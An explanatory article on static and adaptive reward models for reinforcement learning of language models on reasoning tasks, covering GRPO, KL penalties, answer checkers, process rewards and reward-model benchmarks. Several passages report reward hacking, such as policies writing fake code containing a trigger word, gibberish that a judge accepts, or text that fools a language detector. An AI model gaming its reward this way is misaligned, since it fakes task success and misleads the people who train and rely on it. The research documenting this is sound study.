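# Static and adaptive reward models for aligning language models on reasoning tasks

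## Fixed and adaptive rewards in training on reasoning tasks

After a large language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further. For mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps of reasoning, much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model (the policy) writes answers, a scorer gives each answer a number (the reward signal), and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A static reward keeps the same rules, weights and criteria throughout training, while an adaptive reward changes in response to the policy, the task or new evidence about which answers are good.

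The Chinese company DeepSeek has used both fixed and adaptive rewards. In January 2025 it reported training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with fixed rules for accuracy and format. The developers did not use a trained neural scorer because of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer rather than by giving better answers, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In a later report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it uses a language model as a judge and trains it together with the policy.

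### The training loop

In each round of training, the policy writes a group of answers to a question, commonly 8 or 16, and the scorer marks each one. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less. The next round samples fresh answers from the changed policy. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) points out that answering the same question repeatedly measures how uncertain the policy still is about it. The repeated answers also supply the contrast between right and wrong attempts that the update depends on.

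The policy generates its own training data, so the answers being scored change during training. A scorer that works well early on may later be applied to quite different answers. This change is the main argument for adaptive rewards.

### Where the score comes from

The simplest scorer is an answer checker, a program that gives reward by rule. In the mathematics experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025), the program extracts the final answer from a marked box in the solution and returns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests. Checkers are consistent and take little compute, but they need a known answer or a test suite. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) adds that many checkers give feedback only at the end of a solution, so the policy gets little information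 about which step went wrong.

A reward model is a trained model that scores answers, so it can handle questions with no reference answer. The common way to build one starts from pairs of answers to the same question, where a person or a program has marked one as better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this family of methods, derives the training loss from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, which dates from 1952:

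loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_good and r_bad are the scores that the reward model gives to the better and the worse answer. The sigmoid function σ converts the difference between them into the model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the better answer. The loss falls as this probability rises. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the better answer scores two points higher than the worse one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

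The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 from such a model is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same question.

Reward models differ in how much of the answer each score covers. An outcome reward model scores the complete answer. For reasoning tasks, it can be trained on single answers labeled correct or incorrect, without pairs, using ordinary cross-entropy loss on the label. The label depends only on the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number counts as correct.

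A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, either in addition to the final answer or instead of it. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for whether a step is logically correct from labels for how likely the solution is to reach a correct answer from that step. The two can disagree, since restating the problem in other words is a correct step that brings the solution no closer to its end. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the R1 project and dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right, and they also had problems with reward hacking and the burden of retraining.

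Reward models also differ in the form of their output. A scalar reward model reads the question and the answer and returns a number, usually through a small extra layer on top of a language model. A generative reward model first writes an assessment, and software then extracts the score from the text or from the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Yes". The assessment can follow a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a language model judging the answer against each criterion, after which the training code combines the judgments into one number. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks where answers are not simply right or wrong, but the reward then depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Writing an assessment for every answer also takes more computing time than returning a number directly.

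### The KL penalty

Many training recipes subtract a penalty from the reward. With x for the question and y for the answer, the policy π then maximises

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In practice the training code samples an answer from the policy and takes the log of its probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference model; the average of this difference over many answers estimates the divergence. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write a certain answer, that answer contributes about 2.3. At β = 0.05 the cost is then roughly 0.12 points of reward.

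Lambert shows that the policy that maximises the whole expression gives each answer a probability proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(R/β). Suppose the reference model produces two answers equally often, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy produces the better answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and almost always at β = 0.1.

Trainers use the penalty to keep the policy's language from degenerating, to limit forgetting and to delay over-optimisation, when the measured reward still rises but true quality falls. The basic reason for the penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty does not always prevent this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter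 policy against a fixed 14-billion-parameter judge at penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight, as measured by a stronger judge that was not used in training.

Many developers now omit the penalty when an answer checker supplies the reward. In *Lecture 10* of the textbook's accompanying course, Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi series from K2 to K3 among the 2026 recipes without it, and observes that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

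### From scores to updates

The optimiser needs to know how much better each answer was than could be expected, a quantity known as the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *DeepSeek-V4* still uses, computes it within the group of answers to one question:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take four answers with scores 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. The optimiser pushes up the probability of every token in the two correct answers and pushes down the tokens of the other two. (Software that divides by the group size minus one when it computes the standard deviation gets 0.58 instead, and advantages of ±0.87.)

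When four answers to a question all score 1, or all score 0, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. This state is called saturation. The reward may be perfectly accurate, but it no longer separates one answer from another.

Saturation is common. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. When p is 0.9 and G is 8, all eight answers are correct in 43% of groups. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using success rates measured on Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of 8, 44% of problems would yield no update. Increasing the group size to 64 reduces the figure only to 17%. Saturation also becomes more common as training succeeds, because the policy learns to answer more questions correctly every time.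 *DAPO* (2025) deals with it by sampling extra questions and discarding those with unanimous groups.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also amplify noise when a reward model replaces a checker. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 1, 0, 0. If the four answers are equally good and the 0.1 gap is only noise in the reward model, the update still favours two of them as strongly as if the other two were wrong. A finer-grained reward can therefore restore a useful training signal on a saturated question, but only if the differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, would reduce the advantages to ±0.05 in this example.

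### What can adapt, and when

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain why policy drift is a problem for learned reward models. The number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so a reward model always has to judge text unlike its training examples. As the policy changes, the reward model has to extrapolate further from those examples. Trainers can change several parts of the reward so that it keeps up with the policy.

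One way to adapt the reward is to update the reward model's weights, and *DeepSeekMath* is an early example. After training the policy for a while, the developers trained the reward model further on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data, and then resumed training the policy. Performance rose over two such rounds, mostly in the first. Each round also reset the reference model and gave the policy more training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the updated reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* comes closer to co-training, in which the policy and reward model learn in the same run. Its policy also serves as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments.

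A reward model's inputs can also change while its weights stay frozen. The model scores an answer using the question and any further context, such as a reference solution or a retrieved document, so new context can change the score of the same answer. RewardAnything, one of the systems that Liu and colleagues survey, takes principles written in ordinary language when it scores an answer, and needs no retraining when the principles change.

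Reward models usually receive criteria as part of their input, but the source of those criteria is important enough to consider separately. Some systems derive a checklist from each instruction. OnlineRubrics revises its criteria during training because old ones become outdated. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a paper on image generation, contrasts such methods with its own, which learns one weighted rubric from preference data in advance and then keeps it fixed. This fixed rubric provides a static reward, even though it was learned.

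A trainer can also combine a reward for correctness with rewards for style or length and change their weights during training. The first work to apply human-feedback training to language models, in 2019, adjusted the KL penalty in a similar way. As Lambert describes it, the researchers chose a target divergence and used a controller that raised the penalty's weight, β, by up to 2% per step when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Most later recipes used a constant β.

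Finally, the choice of judge can depend on the task. *DeepSeek-V4* uses rules or tests for tasks that are easy to check and a generative reward model for the rest.

Any of these changes can happen from one question to the next or over the course of training, and the difference is easy to miss in a paper's description of its method. For example, a frozen language model that writes a new rubric for each question adapts the reward to the task. But if it receives only the question, its rubrics don't adapt to the policy. If the policy learns by step 500 that confident padding satisfies the rubrics, the rubrics will still reward padding at step 5,000. For the reward to adapt to the policy, the criteria, the weights or the choice of judge must depend on information about the policy's current answers.

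Some parts of training change even when the reward is static. In GRPO, a correct answer that the checker scores 1 gets an advantage of +1.73 if it is the only correct one in a group of four, and +0.58 if three of the four are correct. *DAPO* filters out groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, which changes the questions the policy trains on but not the scoring rule. Neither the advantage calculation nor the filtering makes the reward adaptive in the sense used here, and a fair comparison between a static and an adaptive reward uses the same calculation and filtering for each.

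### What "alignment" means in this literature

In AI safety, alignment usually refers to whether a system acts as people intend and avoids doing harm. Papers on rewards for reasoning often use the word more narrowly, to mean that answers are correct and well supported. Pan and colleagues distinguish "reasoning alignment" from the helpfulness and harmlessness that training on human feedback aims for. Their standard is multi-step inference that stays consistent and carries over to new problems. Liu and colleagues likewise say that reward models for reasoning put more weight on correctness and sound reasoning paths than the reward models used to fit chatbots to human preferences.

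Many rewards do not fully measure even that narrower standard. A checker that compares final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess. A reward for matching a number also does not measure honesty or how the model handles dangerous requests. A higher score on a mathematics test therefore shows that the policy gets more problems of that sort right, but is not by itself evidence of better values. Supporting a claim about the model's values requires testing its conduct before and after training.

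## Deciding whether a fixed answer checker is enough

An answer checker can supply the reward only if a program can check the policy's output against something known, such as a reference answer or unit tests. Most competition mathematics and many programming tasks meet this condition, but most proofs in ordinary language and most open-ended questions do not. Checkers also make mistakes, and some kinds of mistake damage training far more than others.

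### How often checkers are wrong

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench*, a benchmark that measures these mistakes. They collected answers from 22 language models, and at least two people judged each answer. The final test has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer. A checker receives the reference answer and one candidate answer, and must judge whether the candidate is correct.

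*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a policy and its reward model together, evaluates two answer checkers on the mathematical part of this test. One is Math-Verify, an open-source, rule-based checker. The other is Qwen3-4B, a general language model with 4 billion parameters, prompted to act as a judge.

| | Math-Verify | Qwen3-4B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 345 of 549 | 543 of 549 |
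| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 549 | 58 of 549 |
| Precision | 96% | 90% |
| Recall | 63% | 99% |

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is 345 out of 360 for Math-Verify. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, which is 345 out of 549 for Math-Verify. It missed 204 correct answers, largely because the results were not in a form it could extract. The judge missed only six, but it accepted almost four times as many wrong answers as Math-Verify did.

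These precision figures hold only when half the answers are correct. If the policy is still weak and gets only 10% of its answers right, and each checker keeps the same error rates, precision falls to 72% for Math-Verify and 51% for the judge, so about half the answers the judge rewards would be wrong.

Recall varies widely with the data and the software. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on four mathematical datasets and found precision above 99% and average recall of 86%. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, and on a general science dataset one checker recognised only 47% of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. For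 one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on inputs it should have handled. Better parsing may therefore be enough to fix a recall of 63%.

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting a wrong program because the test suite is incomplete. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker found patches that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

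### What each error does to training

When two of four sampled answers to a question are correct, accurate scores give advantages of +1 and −1. If the checker misses one correct answer, the scores become 1, 0, 0, 0. The missed answer gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the two wrong answers, and the optimiser makes it less likely. If the checker instead accepts one of the wrong answers, the scores become 1, 1, 1, 0, and that wrong answer gets the same +0.58 as the correct ones.

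Wrong acceptances affect training most on hard questions. If all four answers are wrong, accurate scores would leave the policy unchanged, but accepting one of them by mistake gives that answer an advantage of +1.73.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the long-run effect when errors are random, so that every correct answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. Their result depends on one number:

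J = (share of correct answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

On average, a correct answer scores J higher than a wrong one, and subtracting the group mean leaves only this difference. In the paper's mathematical model, a policy with J above zero learns more slowly than with perfect rewards but reaches the same final performance. At J = 0 it drifts, and below zero it unlearns. The paper's training runs on Python programming tasks also switched from learning to unlearning at zero. From the table, J is 0.60 for Math-Verify and 0.88 for the Qwen3-4B judge, so the judge is clearly the better reward on this measure.

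J alone is not enough to judge a checker, for two reasons. Real training runs have a limited budget, so slower learning can lower the final score. Also, at equal J, wrong acceptances reduce the score more than missed correct answers do. With J at 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were missed correct answers, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

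The larger problem is that real errors are rarely random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an accurate checker with specific faults added. One fault made the checker reject every correct answer written in English. A Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo policy inserted repeated words that fooled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

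Planted acceptances did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. The policy had learned to write imitation code and invent its output. With "Certainly" as the trigger word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but once every answer contained the word, every answer scored 1 and the reward no longer favored correct ones.

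In another run, the checker accepted answers within a tolerance on either side of the true value. Egashira and colleagues then removed half of that range, so the checker accepted errors on only one side. This lowered the initial error rate but made the training outcome worse, probably because the checker now rewarded the policy for consistently erring in one direction. Neither the error rate nor J at the start of training predicts such results. The 58 wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepted might do little damage if they have nothing in common, but if the judge accepted them because of one phrase, a policy could learn to write that phrase every time.

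However, a model does not always learn to exploit a flaw in the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with incomplete unit tests in which the training reward rose by about 8 points but accuracy on held-out problems barely changed. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

A common compromise is to apply the rules first and have a model check only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as the second stage. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% with rules alone, and training took 25.7% longer. Because the hybrid accepts any answer that either stage accepts, it recovers correct answers that the rules miss but also accepts wrong answers that the judge passes. Pairing Math-Verify with Qwen3-4B on the VerifyBench problems would let through between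 58 and 73 wrong answers.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned a judge of the same size for checking. Its precision and recall improved on a fixed test set, but it was a worse reward. After about 450 training iterations, the policy learned to output a lone "{" or gibberish, which the judge accepted. The training reward jumped, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, independently grading a sample of the policy's answers, marked fewer of them correct. A different checker, xVerify-3B, gives its verdict without writing its reasoning first. In training, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

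### What the reference answer contributes

Replacing rigid rules with an ordinary reward model, which takes only the question and the answer as input, can make checking less accurate. Hong and colleagues tested five such models on the mathematical part of VerifyBench, and they scored between 47% and 53%. Guessing would score 50%, and the rule-based checker Math-Verify scored 79.93%.

The same researchers trained a reward model, VerifyRM, which also reads the reference answer. For training data they kept 58,700 answers on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B agreed. VerifyRM, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 89.42% accuracy, while the larger Qwen3-4B judge reached 94.17%.

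The near-chance results probably understate how well ordinary reward models can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Scores learned from preferences only rank answers to the same question, but this test requires judging each answer on its own. When Yan and colleagues had reference-free reward models compare the correct and the wrong answer to each question, the models picked the correct one 62% to 78% of the time. General language models also need the reference. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a judge dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%. If reference answers exist, it makes little sense to use a scorer that cannot take them as input.

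### What a final-answer checker cannot see

If the reward depends only on the final answer, better parsing and better judges still don't check the reasoning. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that reasoning during training. They chose chess because a chess engine can check most claims a player makes about a position.

They first fine-tuned the policy on 10,000 analyses built from the output of Stockfish, a strong open-source engine. Each analysis considers three candidate moves in a fixed wording. For each move it states such things as whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and the player's chance of winning. The fixed wording lets a simple parser extract every claim. Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles followed, with this reward:

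R = R_format + R_accuracy + λ · Σ w_k · r_k

R_accuracy is a separate network's estimate of the winning chances after the chosen move. Each r_k is a score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, w_k is the weight of that type, and λ sets how much the claims count overall. A win-rate estimate within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's gets full credit, and the credit falls to zero at a difference of 10 points. Kim and colleagues call the method verifiable process supervision. They computed Stockfish's values before training, so checking the claims added about 20 seconds to a training step of roughly 610 seconds.

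For comparison, they trained the same fine-tuned policies without the claim scores. The policies found the best move in 53–54% of positions, up from about 21%, but their analyses got worse. Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy almost always chose the move that its own analysis rated highest. Afterward, it did so in only 31% of positions. Some analyses named the wrong captured piece or described forced checkmates that did not exist. The average error in the Llama policy's win-rate estimates rose from 35 to 73 percentage points. Missing estimates count as errors of 100 points, so part of the increase may come from the policy leaving out more estimates.

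Rewarding the claims left move accuracy about the same, at 54–55%, and reversed most of the decline in reasoning quality. The Llama policy's chosen move agreed with its analysis in 98.5% of positions, and its win-rate error fell to 29 points. The policies' moves also depended more on their written analysis. When the researchers altered the win rates in an analysis, the final move changed in 94% of positions, compared with 42% without claim scores.

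The pattern was similar on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 76% with or without the extra reward, but the share of correct arithmetic steps was 90.5% with it and 65.8% without. In both domains, checking the steps made the reasoning more reliable but hardly increased the number of correct answers.

Kim and colleagues also made the weights adaptive. The training code keeps a running average μ_k of the policy's score on each type of claim, and sets the weight in proportion to

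e^((1 − μ_k) / T)

where a smaller T concentrates the weight on the weakest claims. At T = 0.5, a claim type with an average score of 0.1 gets about five times the weight of one with an average of 0.9. A minimum weight keeps the policy practising what it has already learned. The rules for checking each claim never change, only their relative importance. In the chess runs, the policy soon learned to recognise checks, and the weight of that claim fell from one-seventh to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps. Predicting the continuation remained difficult, and its weight rose to 0.24.

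The win-rate error was 18.66 points with adaptive weights and 21.97 with fixed weights, a reduction of 15.1%. These policies had first been fine-tuned on a million positions. After fine-tuning on 10,000 positions, the gain was modest. Extra weight on a difficult claim seems to help mainly when the policy is already capable enough to improve on it.

### Choosing the reward

A few hundred answers from the policy, labelled by hand, are usually enough to make the choice.

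1. Count missed correct answers and accepted wrong answers separately, for each type of answer. Gupta and Joshi recommend doing this on the policy's own output at both the start and the end of training, since a checker's errors can change as the policy improves.

2. Keep the fixed checker if it misses few correct answers and its wrong acceptances are rare and unrelated. If it misses many, correct the parser and the answer format first. If that is not enough, add a model that reviews only the rejected answers, preferably one that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

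3. Read the wrong answers that the checker accepted. If they share a feature that the policy could easily reproduce, fix the fault before training, however rare it is. Occasional use of an accurate checker is only a partial remedy. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using one every 10 steps rescued runs that would have stalled, but preventing a collapse took one every 2 steps.

4. Add checkable steps if people will read or rely on the reasoning, and if a program can establish whether the intermediate claims are true. Equal weights are a reasonable start. Adaptive weights are worth trying once the policy has mastered some claims and still struggles with others. If only the final answer matters, the chess and GSM8K results give little reason to take on the extra work.

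5. Use a learned reward when no program can decide whether an answer is right. If there is a reference answer but correct responses vary too much in wording for rules, use a judge or reward model that reads the reference. Essays, advice and proofs in ordinary language often have no single reference, and there the usual choice is a reward model or a judge with a rubric. Proofs written for the proof checker Lean are a partial exception: Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem.

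A good benchmark score also does not guarantee that a learned reward will work in training. VerifyRM was 89% accurate on VerifyBench, but when Hong and colleagues used it as a fixed reward, the policy became worse at mathematics than before training.

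## Testing a reward model before training with it

VerifyRM did well on a benchmark but then failed in training, so anyone choosing a reward model needs to know which tests predict how it will perform in use. In an offline test, the reward model scores a fixed set of answers or chooses among answers from a frozen policy. No weights change, so the test takes far less compute than a training run. The most informative tests are usually those that most resemble the reward model's intended use.

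### What each test measures

The most common test is pairwise accuracy. The reward model scores two answers to the same question, one already marked as better, and its accuracy is how often the better one scores higher. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench (2024) applies this test to 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is larger, with more than 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts. GPT-4 labeled the pairs, and human annotators agreed with its labels on only 75–78% of a sample, so an RMB score partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

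RMB also has a stricter test, in which a reward model must rank the best answer above every other answer on a list. Scores are 17.5% lower on average than in the pairwise test. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for judging harmlessness dropped from 66% to 30%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar format for most of its questions, with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing on these questions gives 25%. Leading models score 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

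ProcessBench is a common test for process reward models. It contains worked mathematics solutions in which experts have marked the first wrong step, and the reward model has to find that step.

Two other tests use the reward model to improve a policy's answers. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to each question, and the tester counts how often the answer with the highest reward score is correct. In guided search, the reward model scores partial solutions. Beam search extends several partial solutions one step at a time and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of partial solutions and explores the promising branches more often. Both tests take more compute than scoring a fixed set of answers, because the policy has to generate new text.

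### How well benchmarks predict selection and search

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the reward models that rank highest on a benchmark are also the best at selecting good answers. They had each reward model choose among five answers to questions from other benchmarks, then compared the resulting ranking of reward models with the ranking from the first benchmark. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

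According to Liu and colleagues, the correlation with best-of-N results ranged from −0.4 to 0.4 for RewardBench and from 0 to 0.7 for RMB, depending on the policy and the task. They cite a correlation of about 0.52 for ProcessBench. In the worst cases, picking a reward model by its RewardBench rank would have been worse than picking one at random.

Malik and colleagues found a much stronger relationship. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 results on seven tasks. (Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, not just their order.) Averaging over seven tasks removes some noise, and the models ranged from weak to strong, which tends to raise a correlation. Choosing between two leading models is harder. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated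 with worse results after training.

It also helps to test a reward model on the subject it will be used for. Scores on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 predicted especially well how reward models would perform at selecting answers to mathematics and coding tasks. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests sensitivity to small errors and to style, also found that reward models with higher scores selected better answers in both subjects.

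Liu and colleagues compared six process reward models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They used two 7-billion-parameter policies, one based on Mistral and one on Qwen. The figures below are percentages of problems solved, except in the ProcessBench column.

| Process reward model | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8: Mistral | Best-of-8: Qwen | MCTS: Mistral | MCTS: Qwen | Beam: Mistral | Beam: Qwen |
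|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 23.4 | 40.0 | 79.2 | 41.0 | 77.6 | 41.2 | 79.4 |
| Llama3.1 8B, Mistral data | 36.5 | 42.4 | 77.2 | 45.6 | 75.6 | 43.2 | 79.8 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 45.9 | 48.0 | 80.6 | 49.6 | 81.8 | 51.0 | 80.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 47.2 | **49.6** | 80.0 | **54.2** | 81.6 | **53.2** | **82.2** |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, PRM800K data | 66.5 | 44.2 | 81.0 | 49.6 | 82.2 | 47.0 | 81.0 |
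| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 77.1 | 48.0 | **82.8** | 51.2 | **82.8** | 49.0 | 81.2 |

Skywork 7B scores 30 points below the leader on ProcessBench but came first in four of the six downstream tests. With the Qwen policy, it came fourth in best-of-8 and MCTS, so the best choice also depends on the policy. One point in the downstream tests is only five problems, so the order of close competitors is uncertain. The gap between Skywork 7B and the PRM800K model is larger. With the Mistral policy, the PRM800K model scored 4.6 to 6.2 points lower than Skywork 7B in all three tests, despite scoring 19 points higher on ProcessBench.

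One possible reason is that finding the first error requires a cut-off between good and bad steps, whereas search only requires ranking partial solutions correctly. A reward model with a badly placed cut-off can still rank them well.

The two reward models with the lowest ProcessBench scores were also the bottom two in every downstream test. The benchmark is therefore more useful for ruling out poor reward models than for choosing among good ones.

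### Why accuracy is not enough for reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies. But those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, as long as they matched the training setup. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and policy came from different model lineages, or when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed in this way. The researchers therefore recommend applying a leading reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

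More accurate reward models may be associated with worse training results. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Moderately accurate reward models, rather than the most accurate ones, produced the best policies. However, even the most accurate were right only 69–77% of the time, and the reward models used to score the finished policies were hardly better, at 70–78%. The experiment also used only one dataset and fairly small, old models.

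Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a clearer explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the size of a policy update also depends on how far apart they are. The researchers measure this with reward variance:

reward variance = average of (score − mean score)²

The average is over answers that the current policy writes to one question. Suppose it writes four answers, listed here from best to worst, and two reward models score them:

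| | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Reward model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.092 |

Reward model A ranks all the answers correctly, while reward model B swaps the two middle ones. After subtracting the mean reward, the best answer has an advantage of +0.015 under A and +0.425 under B, so B pushes the policy towards it about 28 times as hard. In the extreme case, a saturated reward model gives every answer the same reward, so the variance is zero.

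Razin and colleagues proved that the minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If every training question looked like this one, that minimum would be about nine times as long under A as under B. The result applies to both true quality and the reward model's score.

The researchers first put all reward models on a common scale, because multiplying every score by 100 would raise the variance without making the reward model any better at telling answers apart. Low variance on that scale can mean that a reward model separates answers the policy rarely writes, such as gibberish and fluent prose, but gives nearly equal scores to the policy's usual attempts.

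The researchers used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five reward models with an accuracy of 59–66% on the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, which gave it 100% accuracy but the lowest variance of the six. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones.

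After one pass through the training questions, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The best predictor, at 0.94, was a measure combining variance with accuracy on both the policy's answers and other models' answers. Six reward models are too few for precise correlations, and including the squeezed model greatly lowers the correlation for accuracy.

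High variance does not make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true quality. In longer runs with inaccurate reward models, true quality levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. The best of the four models differed by policy, so a single leaderboard cannot show which one is best for each.

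The choice of optimiser also matters. The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it, as GRPO does, would raise the advantage of A's best answer to +1.34 and remove A's disadvantage, but it would also amplify any noise in A's closely spaced scores by the same factor.

Some offline tests may predict training results better than pairwise accuracy does. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on a reward model's internal representation of an answer to test whether that representation encodes qualities such as correctness and coherence. Across ten reward models, the classifiers' accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the win rates of policies trained with PPO. But the ten models differed only in the amount of training data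 and which of two Llama models they started from, so it is unclear whether the test would work as well for reward models built in different ways.

### Altering the inputs

A reward model's accuracy does not show which parts of the input its scores depend on. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this by changing the inputs to reward models for mathematics. They removed the question, swapped it for another, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the first half of the solution's steps, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

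Removing the question changed the scores least. Swapping it changed them more, and changing the numbers had the largest effect of the three on GSM8K. Among the cuts, leaving only the final answer changed the scores most. The researchers then repeated best-of-N selection with altered inputs. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, using a Skywork 1.5B process reward model for the Qwen policy and a Llama 8B outcome reward model for the Llama policy.

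| Input to the reward model | Qwen 7B policy, best of 16 | Llama 1B policy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Unaltered | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of steps cut | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of steps cut | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is consistent, and that the question matters little. The Qwen results support this only weakly, because selection added only 2.1 points even with the question included. With the Llama policy, selection added 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points.

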